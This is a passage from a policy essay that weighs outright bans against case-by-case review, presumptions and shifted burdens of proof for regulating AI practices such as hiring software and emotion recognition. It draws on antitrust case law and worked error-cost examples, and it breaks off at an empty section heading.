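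A bright-line ban probably suits some AI practices. Joshua Levine (2025), in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, reports that 18 American states have made it a crime to create pornographic deepfakes of people without their consent. Nearly every instance harms the person shown, since lack of consent is part of the definition, and better image generators will not change that. Courts also knew about the damage from real intimate pictures before anyone could fake them.

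Election deepfakes, on which Levine counts laws in 14 states, are much less uniform. A fake recording in which a candidate withdraws from the race deceives voters, while an obvious parody may make a fair political point. Dickinson says no one knows whether preventing the deception is worth losing the parody. A legislator could more confidently ban a narrower category, such as false statements about when and where to vote.

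Mood scores used for promotions are fairly uniform, but authorities have decided few cases like the one against Budapest Bank. The technology is also changing, so evidence that today's scores are inaccurate may soon be out of date. Tools that screen job applications do worse on Yoo's test because they range from keyword filters to language models that rank candidates. The same product may also be fair in one company and biased in another.

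Yoo also sees a case for rules where a remedy needs continuing supervision, which courts are bad at. He cites a railway terminal dispute that reached the Supreme Court three times because the parties kept disagreeing about prices. AI companies update their software frequently, so a court that clears a hiring tool in March may have judged a version that nobody uses by June. This is a good reason to give the job to a specialised agency, though the agency could still review uses one by one.

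### What supporters of review propose for AI

*ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, which the International Center for Law & Economics sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, recommends "strategic forbearance". Authorities would enforce existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products, collect evidence, and write specific rules only when they knew more. Agencies would use waivers, pilot programmes and conditional approvals to let companies try AI where old rules stand in the way. Any new AI rules would have an expiry date. Congress would stop the states from regulating how companies design and train models, but states could still enforce their general laws.

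The International Center for Law & Economics takes a 2004 law on commercial space travel as its model. Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from issuing safety regulations for human spaceflight until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to warn passengers of the risks in writing, disclose their safety records and obtain consent. The FAA could still license launches, investigate accidents and protect the general public. According to the organisation, the flights have given the FAA the data to write better standards. But rocket accidents are obvious and the passengers knew they were taking part in an experiment, whereas a job applicant rejected by software may never learn that software was involved.

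In a paper published by the libertarian Cato Institute in June 2025, Levine recommends that state and local governments find out what existing law covers before adding to it. He also favors sandboxes and pilots in which companies get some protection from liability while officials learn about the risks. He cites Utah, where a law clarifies how existing rules apply to AI in licensed professions and offers companies targeted relief from regulation.

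Levine compares the United States with the EU to argue that strict regulation has economic costs. In 2023, for example, venture capital investment in American startups was 165 per cent greater than in European ones. But the EU's bans on AI practices did not apply until 2025, and the two economies differ in many other ways. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the economic cost of banning a particular practice.

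Both organisations argue for light regulation generally. The International Center for Law & Economics says that audits and disclosures have little to do with safety, and Levine warns that large companies may use audits and impact assessments to keep out smaller rivals. Yet these tools also give a reviewer evidence about effects, so a legislator who accepts the argument for discovery may reasonably want more of them.

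Dickinson relies mainly on the courts. He recommends that lawmakers prefer general laws to laws about particular technologies, admit how little they can predict, let judges adapt existing law, and allow innovation until it demonstrably does harm. For example, he argues that a chatbot's maker can already be liable under defamation law if a defective design caused a false statement, or if the maker kept publishing the statement after learning of it.

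Dickinson is much less keen on review by agencies. The US Food and Drug Administration judges drugs one at a time, and he thinks it is too cautious because the public blames it for approving a harmful drug but rarely notices the patients who go without a good one. His argument therefore supports review by courts after harm occurs, not a requirement that companies get permission first.

Dickinson's main example of a bad technology law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress aimed it at hackers, but a 1996 amendment extended it to practically any computer on the internet. Prosecutors and employers then used it against people who had only broken rules about computer use, until the Supreme Court rejected that reading of the law in 2021. The trouble came largely from the vague phrase "exceeds authorized access", whose meaning divided the courts for years. The example is a good argument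 against vague statutes, but a clear ban on breaking into computers would have avoided much of the problem.

### Whether enough cases reach a decision

Courts and agencies learn from case-by-case review only if people bring cases, a court or agency decides them, and the reasons become public. The International Center for Law & Economics gives several examples to show that existing law already applies to AI. A tutoring company paid $365,000 to settle allegations that its software automatically rejected older job applicants. The FTC issued an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", allegedly without testing whether it could do a lawyer's work. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting the tenants in a lawsuit over screening software. These actions may have helped the people affected, but none is a court ruling on whether a type of AI does more harm than good.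 Manne expects clear cases to settle and novel ones to reach court, but the first cases about a new technology may also settle, leaving the next judge little to learn from.

A waiver process can also fail to produce a decision. In January 2018, General Motors asked the US road safety agency to exempt a self-driving car from standards written for human drivers. The agency took 15 months to invite public comments, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 before the agency had decided.

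Cases that do reach court may fail for lack of evidence. Dickinson admits that nobody may be able to prove fault when an opaque system causes an accident. He suggests that courts could impose liability without fault, or presume negligence and leave the company to disprove it. In litigation over Toyota cars that suddenly accelerated, a judge let the claims go forward even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the precise software error.

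Manne was responding to the legal scholar Ramsi Woodcock, who argues that review is so expensive that underfunded agencies bring few cases and leave harmful conduct alone. Manne replies that there may be few cases because the law deters the worst conduct. No per se rule forbids a merger that would create a monopoly, for instance, but companies rarely attempt one because they expect the authorities to block it. He also doubts that a lack of money explains the decline in enforcement. The Justice Department's antitrust division filed 13 monopolisation cases in 1972, one in 1981 and none in the five years to 2019, while its inflation-adjusted budget almost tripled. Manne acknowledges that these figures leave out other enforcers and changes in the cost of litigation.

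He also acknowledges that a low number of cases is equally consistent with weak, good and excessive enforcement. To tell them apart, a regulator could inspect a random sample of firms and compare them with similar firms in a place without the law.

| Situation | Cases brought | Harmful uses in a random sample | Harmless uses, compared with a place without the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement | Few | Many | About the same |
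| Effective deterrence | Few | Few | About the same |
| Excessive deterrence | Few | Few | Fewer |

In this table, a practice that was never harmful would look the same as one whose harmful uses the law had deterred, so the regulator would also need to check whether harmful uses were more common where the law did not apply.

New York City's law on AI hiring tools has had a partial test of this kind. *Null Compliance* (2024) explains that since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to obtain and publish an audit of racial and gender disparities. The law requires disclosure rather than a review of effects, but it raises the same question about low numbers. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and reports from only 19 audits appeared in the first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring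 Decisions*.

The city received just two complaints in two years, but this was poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's enforcement agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city's complaint line reached the right place. Applicants also often do not know that AI has screened them, according to the Comptroller's press release, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted.

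But Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that the law had led some employers to give up such tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it. That was a gain only if the tools were more biased than the recruiters who replaced them. To find out, the city would need selection rates from before and after the change, but the law requires audits only from employers that use the tools.

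## The case for outright bans

Case-by-case review protects people only when the enforcing agency can afford to investigate. New York City's agency checked 32 companies under the city's law on AI hiring tools, so other employers that ignored the law ran little risk. Woodcock (2021), in *The Hidden Rules of a Modest Antitrust*, argues that American antitrust law has had this problem for decades. From the 1970s, the Supreme Court moved one practice after another from the per se rule to the rule of reason, hoping to make fewer mistakes. Enforcers did not have the money for the extra investigations, so they brought fewer cases, and conduct that courts were supposed to examine carefully became legal in practice.

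### Why review runs out of money

Much of the cost Woodcock describes arises before anyone goes to court. An agency looking for a case under a per se rule only has to find the practice, but under the rule of reason it also has to find out whether the practice did harm, because losing a case damages its reputation and can reduce its funding. Some reformers want defendants to prove that their conduct is harmless. Woodcock replies that this would make cases easier to win, but agencies would still have to work out which ones to bring. Private lawyers are unlikely to find these cases for them, because a successful plaintiff receives three times its losses under either rule, with nothing extra for the added cost of finding a rule of reason case.

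Manne's figures show the Justice Department's antitrust budget almost tripling, but they are adjusted only for inflation, not for economic growth. Woodcock adjusts the combined antitrust budget of the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for both, and for gains in government productivity. On this measure, the 2015 budget was about a seventh of its 1942 peak and the lowest since 1908. Woodcock's adjustment assumes that an economy twice as large has twice as much conduct to police. This is a rough guess, but adjusting for inflation alone clearly understates how much the work has grown.

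### What a small budget does to the calculation

Suppose that 40 of 100 uses of an AI practice are harmful, and that the other figures match the first example of the error-cost calculation. Each harmful use does €10,000 of harm, each harmless use brings €5,000 of benefit, and each review costs €500. Reviewers wrongly block 10 per cent of harmless uses and wrongly permit 30 per cent of harmful ones. The average loss per use is then €2,000 if every use is reviewed, €3,000 if the practice is banned and €4,000 if every use is permitted.

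Review is the best of the three if the agency can afford it. But an agency with €15,000 can review only 30 of the 100 uses, and the other 70 go ahead. The loss is then

0.3 × 2.0 + 0.7 × 4.0 = 3.4

which is worse than the ban. The two are equal when the agency can review half of the uses.

Woodcock would review the 30 uses and ban the 70, rather than ban all 100, which reduces the loss to 2.7 (0.3 × 2.0 + 0.7 × 3.0). When the agency cannot review a type of conduct, he would ban it if it is "mostly bad" and permit it if it is mostly good. He judges this by the value of the harm and benefit, not by the number of uses. Only 40 per cent of the uses in the example are harmful, but they do €400,000 of damage, against €300,000 of benefit from the rest.

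The model behind this rule makes strong assumptions. The court sees all unclear conduct as equally likely to do harm, so it may choose which cases to review arbitrarily. A ban stops everything it covers. Review makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate, which must be below 50 per cent. The budget is fixed, permission costs nothing, and review costs more than enforcing a ban. The assumption of equal error rates matters little here, since full review would lose 1.9 instead of 2.0 if reviewers got 20 per cent of each kind of use wrong.

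### Three ways a ban can reduce errors

Woodcock's 2021 article *Per Se in Itself* describes three situations in which bans may be needed to minimise errors, even though they condemn some good conduct. In the simplest, an agency bans the uses that it lacks the resources to review.

A complete ban can be best even when the agency has the capacity to review every use, as the earlier calculation showed for practices that mostly do harm. If reviewers approve 20 per cent of harmful uses and reject 20 per cent of harmless ones, a ban is better than review when the total harm is more than four times the total benefit. If each harmful use does twice as much harm as a harmless one does good, more than two thirds of uses would have to be harmful for a ban to be better.

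Woodcock's most original argument is that banning some conduct can free money for better review of the rest. Suppose an agency can afford only poor review of all 100 uses and gets 40 per cent of both kinds wrong. The average loss is 2.8 per use, slightly less than the 3.0 from a ban. If the agency bans half of the uses and spends twice as much on each remaining review, and this halves the error rates, the average loss falls to 2.2 (0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 3.0). Banning half helps only when review is poor to begin with. If reviewers already got only 20 per cent wrong, the average loss from reviewing every use would be 1.4, and banning half to cut the error rates to 10 per cent would raise it to 1.85.

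Manne points out that a legislature, unlike the Supreme Court, can increase the budget. In the first example, reviewing all 100 uses instead of 30 would cost another €35,000 but reduce the total loss, including review costs, by €140,000. Woodcock's argument therefore supports a ban on AI practices only if legislators will not pay for proper review. His budget figures give some reason to expect that they won't, or that a later legislature will cut the money without removing the duty to review.

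### Manne's answer

Manne objects that courts often cannot know whether a type of conduct is more likely than not to do harm, and so have no basis for making a ban the default. He also points out that Woodcock's model does not specify how much each kind of mistake costs, so its result depends on what the user already believes. For example, if a harmful use cost €5,000 instead of €10,000, losses would be 2.0 under permission and 3.0 under a ban, and Woodcock's rule would require the court to permit whatever it could not review.

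Woodcock accepts that the answer depends on beliefs, but he objects that the Court let permission become the default without ever deciding what it believed. An agency that can't review 70 uses still has to choose a default for them, and permitting them is also a guess.

The calculation supports Woodcock on this point. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that 10 per cent or 70 per cent of uses are harmful. The losses per use, again in thousands of euros, are:

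| Policy for 100 uses | 10% harmful | 70% harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit all | 1.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| Review 30, permit 70 | 1.08 | 5.73 | 3.40 |
| Review 30, ban 70 | 3.53 | 1.88 | 2.70 |
| Ban all | 4.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The average losses are the same as if the regulator were certain that 40 per cent of uses were harmful, because each loss changes linearly with the harmful share. Uncertainty alone therefore does not favor permission. A regulator who can choose only once should act on its average estimate, even though that estimate may be badly wrong. If only 10 per cent of uses turn out to be harmful, the complete ban will have caused more than four times the loss that permission would have.

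Manne's objection is stronger when the regulator can change its mind, because he argues that review produces evidence. A regulator that learned the true share would permit the practice at 10 per cent and ban it at 70 per cent, for an average loss of 1.25. It would have little chance to learn the share under a complete ban, but it could do so by reviewing 30 uses and banning the rest. Reviewers would stop about five of the 30 if the true share were 10 per cent and about 16 if it were 70 per cent, so the regulator could easily tell which share was right. It would have to pick the 30 at random, because firms that volunteered would probably have better products. Uncertainty is therefore a good argument against banning every use, but it does not justify permitting the uses that the agency has no time to review.

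Manne's point about deterrence is a stronger objection to the example. The loss of 3.4 assumes that firms carry on with the 70 unreviewed uses as if there were no law, but firms don't know in advance which uses the agency will review. If fear of review stops one in seven of the harmful uses among the 70, and none of the harmless ones, partial review does as well as a complete ban. If it stops one in four, partial review does as well as Woodcock's mixture. But if firms give up harmless and harmful uses at the same rate, review has to deter 57 per cent of both to match the complete ban.

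Nobody has measured these rates for AI at work. For mergers, Manne cites a claim that the American agencies won nearly 85 per cent of their challenges over 20 years, which suggests that companies have reason to fear a challenge. But an agency that brought only its safest cases would also win most of them.

Heavier fines might deter more firms without more reviews. Woodcock cites an earlier model by the economists Yannis Katsoulacos and David Ulph in support of banning very harmful conduct. In a more general model, which allows penalties to vary, Katsoulacos and Ulph find that a per se standard is never better than an effects-based one when they consider every assumption about who knows what. This is a serious challenge to the case for bans, but it depends on choosing the right penalty, which is also difficult for a legislator who does not know how much harm a practice does.

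### What a ban costs to enforce

Bans also need inspectors. If checking that a firm obeys the ban costs €100 per use, the agency spends €10,000 of its €15,000 checking all 100 uses. A full review costs €400 more than a check, so the remaining €5,000 pays for 12 reviews instead of 30. The loss from Woodcock's mixture rises from 2.7 to about 3.0, still below the 3.4 from reviewing 30 uses and permitting the rest.

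These costs help explain Woodcock's surprising result that reviewing a practice the law used to permit can increase the total number of harmful mistakes. In 2013 the Supreme Court allowed review of settlements in which a drug company pays a generic drug maker to stay out of the market. Woodcock thinks such payments should be illegal per se, but he argues that the decision probably did harm because agencies had to take the money for these cases from other work.

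In the example, one extra review takes as many resources as checking five banned uses. The review reduces the loss from mistakes on a permitted use from 4.0 to 1.5, a gain of 2.5. But if firms start to ignore the ban in the five unchecked cases, the loss on each rises from 3.0 to 4.0, adding 5.0 in total, which is more than the review gained. The same may happen when a legislator gives an AI regulator new practices to review without new staff.

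### How clear lines help firms and regulators

A clear ban makes it easier for firms to police themselves, and the agency needs fewer inspectors when they do. A product manager can see whether a program analyses employees' voices, but can hardly predict whether it will lead a customer to promote the wrong person. The company's lawyers can put the ban on a checklist. An engineer who doesn't want to build the feature can point to the law, and an employee who reports the feature only has to show that it exists.

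Manne, who prefers review for most unclear conduct, agrees that per se rules give firms more certainty. He expects that if the law clearly prohibited all mergers above a certain size, hardly anyone would attempt one.

Self-policing depends on clear wording, but a ban can be as vague as any standard. The World Economic Forum (2025) discusses a proposed ban on AI that advises on weapons of mass destruction. Whether advice is effective depends on what the user intends and already knows. The same chemistry answer may help one person with homework and give another the missing step in making a weapon, so the developer cannot always tell from the answer alone whether it is legal.

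A clear ban also gives a rich defendant less to argue about. Woodcock quotes Jonathan Baker and Steven Salop, who observe that agencies can fight only a few cases at once against wealthy companies and may therefore accept weak settlements. In a review of the mood score, the vendor could commission studies of its accuracy, its benefits and what managers would do without it. The regulator would need experts to answer each study, whereas under a ban the studies would be irrelevant.

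Woodcock suspects that wealthy defendants helped bring about the shift to the rule of reason by funding the Chicago School, the scholarly movement most sceptical of antitrust enforcement. He admits that the history is less simple, because Justice Louis Brandeis, a progressive critic of big business, first gave the rule its content in 1918.

Rich defendants can still fight over whether a ban applies to them. Manne notes that a court has to decide whether a practice falls under a per se rule before condemning it, and that new practices rarely match old ones exactly. The maker of a mood score might spend heavily to show that its product measures fatigue rather than mood. That dispute is narrower than one over all the product's effects, so the regulator should usually need less money to win it.

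Agencies sometimes take on very large companies without a per se rule. Manne mentions the American cases against Qualcomm, Facebook and Google, to which federal enforcers devoted vast resources. The Federal Trade Commission lost the Qualcomm case on appeal in 2020. These cases show that an agency can review a rich company's conduct, but they are little evidence that it could review the conduct of thousands of employers.

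### Products that fall just outside the ban

When a ban's limits are clear to inspectors, they are also clear to firms that want to redesign a product to avoid it. Under the EU ban on inferring workers' emotions, for example, a vendor could switch from analyzing voices to analyzing the text of emails. An employer determined to monitor its staff would probably buy the new version, while a research team with a harmless project might give up.

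A little redesign of this kind is enough to remove the advantage of a ban. If all the harmless uses in the example stop but one in ten harmful ones continues in a redesigned form, the loss rises from 3.0 to 3.4, the same as for the agency that reviews 30 uses and permits the rest. The loss is also 3.4 if one in ten harmful users ignores the ban. Legislators can respond to redesigns with a broader definition, but a ban on inferring mood from any data might also cover a program that flags threatening messages between colleagues.

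Woodcock's model leaves this out because it assumes that conduct stays in whatever category the law puts it in. He applies the model to restrictions that manufacturers placed on retailers, such as where they could sell. Before 1977, these were illegal per se if the retailer had bought the goods, but courts reviewed them case by case if the manufacturer still owned them. The Supreme Court abandoned the distinction as arbitrary. Woodcock thinks the Court could have kept the ban on one group to save money, since nothing suggested that either was worse. But a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by keeping ownership of the goods until the retailer sold them. Choosing cases for review at random would prevent this kind of evasion, although a legislature might struggle to explain why only one of two identical firms gets a hearing.

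### Rights that do not depend on a balance

Some supporters of bans reject this way of calculating. During the negotiations on the EU AI Act, civil-society groups including European Digital Rights and Access Now asked legislators to prohibit emotion recognition outright because they considered it incompatible with fundamental rights. On this view, an employee's privacy should not depend on how much other people gain from invading it, as it does in the cost calculation. If each harmless use brought €10,000 instead of €5,000, the loss from a ban would double to 6.0, and permission, at 4.0, would become the better choice. The employees harmed by the software would then lose their protection because the software had become more profitable elsewhere.

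Courts in other areas of law already refuse to make this trade. Woodcock points out that a court trying a murder doesn't ask whether people are happier without the victim, and that a trespasser is liable even if society gained from the trespass. He overstates the contrast when he says that only antitrust examines the effects of conduct case by case. In negligence cases, courts decide whether someone took reasonable care, and in copyright cases, American courts excuse copying that they find to be fair use. But his examples show that a legal system can protect some interests without weighing each time what society loses by protecting them.

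The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, combines this idea with concern about the scale of harm. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" against "universally unacceptable risks". The word "unacceptable" suggests that no benefit could justify these risks. But Fast Company (2025) reports that the call presents red lines as narrow prohibitions on the most severe and potentially irreversible risks, not as a moratorium on AI. Its supporters mention, among other dangers, AI that designs biological agents on its own. The possible harm is so large that people can want to prevent it without relying on a theory of rights.

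A ban meant to prevent catastrophe, unlike one based on rights, depends on whether the practice could cause one. If good evidence shows that it can't, legislators should lift the ban.

Even a ban based on rights needs a boundary, and people who agree on the right may disagree about where the boundary lies. The World Economic Forum gives the example of discrimination, because legally protected groups vary widely between jurisdictions and areas of use. When legislators write the definition and any exceptions, such as the EU's for medical and safety uses, they do some of the weighing that supporters of bans want to keep out of individual cases.

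## The case for presumptions, exceptions and shifted burdens of proof

Adding exceptions to a ban moves it partway towards case-by-case review. Antitrust lawyers often treat the two as ends of a scale. Feng (2022) puts the per se rule at one end and the rule of reason at the other, with a shorter form of review in between. A rule's position on the scale determines who has to produce evidence, how much they need, and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

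An exception removes a defined group of uses from a ban. Legislators can also attach a condition, such as the safeguards test in the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes. A presumption covers the whole category but lets one side rebut it in a particular case. American antitrust courts have used presumptions of very different strengths.

### The quick look

The "quick look" is the strictest method short of the per se rule. If the plaintiff shows that rivals agreed to restrict something as basic as price or output, the court condemns the agreement unless the defendant can justify it. The plaintiff doesn't have to analyse the market first.

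The method draws heavily on *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, limited how many football games its members could sell to television and fixed the prices. Such an agreement would ordinarily be illegal per se. But teams cannot play without agreeing on rules, so the Supreme Court let the NCAA try to justify the agreement. The Justice Department had recommended testing the NCAA's justifications without a "full-blown" inquiry.

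The Court placed a "heavy burden" on the NCAA, which failed to meet it. The NCAA argued that joint selling was efficient, but an efficient seller would have sold more games, and the plan reduced the number sold. It said that limiting broadcasts protected ticket sales, but the plan allowed broadcasts throughout the hours when colleges were playing. It also said the plan kept teams evenly matched. But the plan did not limit what colleges spent on football, and college basketball had stayed competitive without such a plan.

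A quick look reduces false acquittals because plaintiffs no longer lose when they can't afford a market study. It should also produce fewer false convictions than the per se rule, since defendants can try to justify their conduct. It saved little money in the NCAA case, because the trial court had already studied the market in detail.

In *California Dental* (1999), the justices disagreed about how much a defendant must do to escape a quick look. About three-quarters of California's dentists belonged to an association with rules against misleading advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that the association also used these rules against truthful advertising, objecting, for example, to the phrase "gentle dentistry in a caring environment". One witness said an advertisement for a general discount would need about two pages of the telephone book to comply.

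The FTC condemned the rules after a brief analysis, and an appeals court agreed, but five of the nine Supreme Court justices did not. They reserved this quick look for agreements whose harm would be clear to "an observer with even a rudimentary understanding of economics". Patients find it hard to check what dentists say, so the rules might have helped competition by keeping out misleading claims. The majority did not decide whether they had, but held that a plausible explanation was enough to require a fuller inquiry.

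Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the other four, accepted that the explanation was plausible but found almost no evidence for it. The association had made little effort to separate false claims from true ones, and he thought a defendant who offers a justification should have to prove it. The majority's approach protects more harmless agreements, but it lets a defendant escape the quick look by offering a plausible theory without evidence.

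In *NCAA v. Alston*, where college athletes challenged limits on their pay and benefits, the Supreme Court (2021) said that a quick look can sometimes clear a practice by showing that it does no harm, as well as condemn one. The Court's example, according to the law firm Snell & Wilmer, was a joint venture whose market share is too small to threaten competition. The Court put the NCAA's limits in "the great in-between" and applied the full rule of reason. *Disapproval of Quick-Look Approval* (2022) objects that courts invented the method to make obviously harmful agreements easier to condemn, and that the justices turned it to the opposite use without acknowledging this purpose.

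### The three-step test

For cases in the middle, courts have organised the rule of reason into three steps. The plaintiff first proves that the restraint substantially harms competition. The defendant must then show that the restraint also benefits competition. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing, as Feng puts it, that substantially less restrictive rules could achieve the same benefit. This saves money because the case can end as soon as one side fails to meet its burden.

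Small changes to the third step matter greatly. According to Constantine Cannon's *Supreme Court Slams NCAA's Procompetitive Rationale in Unanimous Ruling*, some courts had required defendants to prove that they had chosen the least restrictive means. Under *Alston*, plaintiffs must instead show that a restraint is "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary". This reduces wrongful findings of liability against firms whose rules are slightly too strict. Balsam (2021) reads the decision as tolerating some harm to competition where consumers gain enough, and stresses that the Court did not want judges to treat the steps as "a rote checklist".

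The athletes won under this test, but its first step was unusually easy for them. Crowell & Moring's *NCAA v. Alston Signals Peril for the NCAA's Amateurism Defense* points out that the NCAA largely conceded the critical evidence on its market power and on the harm to competition. Few rejected job applicants could expect an employer to concede as much.

### The presumption refused in *Actavis*

In *FTC v. Actavis*, a drug company had sued makers of generic copies for infringing its patent, then allegedly paid them millions of dollars to stay out of the market for some years. The FTC asked for a presumption that such payments are illegal. The appeals court had given them near-automatic immunity, as long as the deal stayed within the scope of the patent.

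The Supreme Court (2013) rejected both positions. A payment may be no more than the legal costs that a settlement saves, or it may pay for real services such as marketing the drug. Its effect depends on its size and purpose and may vary between industries, so the FTC had to prove its case under the rule of reason.

But the Court also made that proof easier. It imagined a patent with ten years left that earns its owner an extra $50 million a year, so losing it would cost $500 million. Suppose the owner pays a challenger $200 million to stay away for those ten years, and legal costs and services explain only $15 million of this. A risk-neutral owner would pay the other $185 million only if it thought there was at least a 37 per cent chance of losing the patent (185 / 500). The FTC can therefore use the unexplained payment as evidence that the patent is weak, without a trial about the patent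 inside the antitrust trial.

A cautious owner might pay as much to protect a stronger patent. The Court replied that such a payment is probably still meant to prevent the risk of competition, and that preventing this risk is the harm that matters. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting with two colleagues, thought a patent already entitled its owner to exclude rivals, and expected the "amorphous" rule of reason to discourage settlements.

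AI regulators could use indirect evidence in a similar way. If a vendor has tested its hiring software for bias and refuses to show the results, a reviewer can reasonably suspect that the tests found bias.

### Easterbrook's filters

The devices so far mostly help plaintiffs. Easterbrook wanted presumptions that would end weak cases before a court tried to measure a practice's benefits. He proposed five filters:

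1. The plaintiff must show that the defendants have market power, meaning that they can raise prices significantly without losing too many customers.
2. The plaintiff must show that the practice could enrich the defendants by harming consumers.
3. The court checks whether rival firms make and sell their products in different ways. If so, competition between those ways of doing business should protect consumers.
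4. The court asks whether the evidence is consistent with a fall in output. A practice that has lasted for years without costing the firm market share is probably harmless.
5. The court considers who is suing. A complaint from a business rival often suggests that the practice is good for consumers.

Only cases that pass all five filters would get a full review. A bare price-fixing agreement would still be illegal once the plaintiff had passed the first two. But in *NCAA*, the Supreme Court did not require proof of market power for such an agreement. Easterbrook answers that firms without market power cannot do much harm, and that judges often struggle to tell whether an agreement is a bare restraint or part of something useful.

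The first filter could have prevented a lot of litigation. A case about the television maker Sylvania's restrictions on dealers lasted more than a decade, although the company sold only about 5 per cent of American sets and had more than 100 rivals.

Each filter also removes some sound complaints, and these losses add up. Suppose that 20 of 100 complaints are sound, and that each filter independently removes three-quarters of the unsound complaints that reach it and a tenth of the sound ones. After two filters, about 5 unsound and 16 sound complaints remain. The other three filters remove nearly all of the 5 unsound complaints, but also about 4 of the sound ones.

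Easterbrook accepts such losses because he expects competition to correct a monopoly that courts overlook. The market power filter would work badly for hiring software, since even a tiny employer can reject people because of their race. A better first filter would be whether the software's score influenced who got an interview.

### Similar devices for AI

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses works partly like a presumption. The list covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and anyone who sells a listed system must meet the duties for high-risk AI. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify, but one that scores the applicants would not, because the exemption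 never applies to systems that profile people.

The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies. It has to document its reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request. Providers of harmless products avoid some expensive paperwork, and authorities do not have to approve each product. But if a provider misjudges its system, nobody may notice until an inspection, whereas the defendant in a quick look has to convince a judge.

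The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale would give companies a much heavier burden. In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), they propose "unlawfulness by default" for some AI systems. Before using one, its developer would have to show that it is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that it has a legitimate legal basis and purpose. This rule would allow fewer harmful systems, especially where victims cannot see how a system works. It would also block harmless systems whose developers cannot prove all of this, perhaps because the best evidence would come from using them.

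*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, applies a similar idea to the American government. Congress would prohibit AI by default in certain "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military operations. To use AI there, the president would have to submit a detailed proposal covering the system, its test results, its safeguards and its authorised users. Congress could then permit that system by ordinary legislation, and could set an expiry date. The ban would remain for all other systems, and officials who deliberately broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

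LawAI worries that an AI system might obey every illegal order, while soldiers and civil servants can refuse one. It gives the example of a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications to find crimes. A malicious government could use such a system against its opponents, and defendants rarely manage to prove that a prosecution was selective. LawAI also thinks Congress can judge a specific system more easily than it can write rules for every future one.

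Under this proposal, a useful system stays banned if Congress fails to act. LawAI accepts that gridlock is a serious objection, but expects automation of the executive without stronger oversight to be disastrous. The proposal would give Congress its own office of AI experts and exempt testing and narrow AI systems from approval. The effort of passing a law for each system is easier to justify when one system could do the work of a whole department than when thousands of employers each want to install a program.

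Regulatory sandboxes help when evidence about a system can come only from real use. Under the EU AI Act, a provider and an authority agree on a plan, test the system under supervision for a limited time, and finish with a report that the provider can use to show compliance. The provider is still liable for any damage it causes, but authorities do not fine it if it follows the plan and their guidance in good faith. A sandbox limits the damage from a mistake while a practice is in Kaivanto's amber zone, but it does not settle who should win a doubtful case.

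### Scoring job applicants under four rules

Suppose an employer uses AI to score applicants and interviews those with the highest scores. In one year 50 women and 50 men apply, and the software selects 10 women and 15 men. Women's selection rate is two-thirds of men's. But if the software treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about three times in ten, so the gap does not prove bias. The employer cannot prove that the software is fair either, because with the usual 95 per cent margin of error, the figures are compatible with anything from a 7-point advantage for women to a 27-point advantage for men.

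| Rule | Evidence shows the tool is fair | Evidence points weakly to bias | Evidence shows bias | Evidence settles nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Rebuttable presumption of illegality | Continues | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Neutral review | Continues | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| Presumption of legality | Continues | Continues | Stops | Continues |

A ban prohibits the tool regardless of the figures. Under a presumption of illegality, the employer has to show that the tool is fair, and 100 applicants are too few to do that. In neutral review, the complainant has to show that bias is more likely than not. The figures are too weak for that as well, so the tool stays. A presumption of legality produces the same result here, but it also protects the employer when the evidence of bias is somewhat stronger, because the complainant needs clear proof.

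Neutral review therefore favors the employer when the evidence is inconclusive. Whether it should depends on the costs of each error. Suppose there are 100 such tools, of which 40 are harmful. As before, each harmful tool causes €10,000 of harm, each harmless one brings €5,000 of benefit, and each review costs €500. Suppose also that reviewers find the truth in half of the cases and learn nothing in the rest. A ban loses €300,000 because it stops all 60 harmless tools. A presumption of illegality loses €200,000, of which €150,000 comes from stopping 30 harmless tools and €50,000 from reviews. Neutral review loses €250,000, of which €200,000 comes from letting 20 harmful tools continue and €50,000 from reviews.

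If only 20 of the 100 tools are harmful, the loss is 150 under neutral review and 250 under a presumption of illegality. The two losses are equal when one third of the tools are harmful. This is also the switching point for a regulator that does no review, because an inconclusive review gives the regulator no new information.

A sandbox could reduce the number of unsettled cases. If ten employers of this size pooled their results in one trial and the selection rates stayed the same, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. The trial would involve 1,000 applicants, while a product sold nationwide might score hundreds of thousands.

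### Disputes over the test and control of the data

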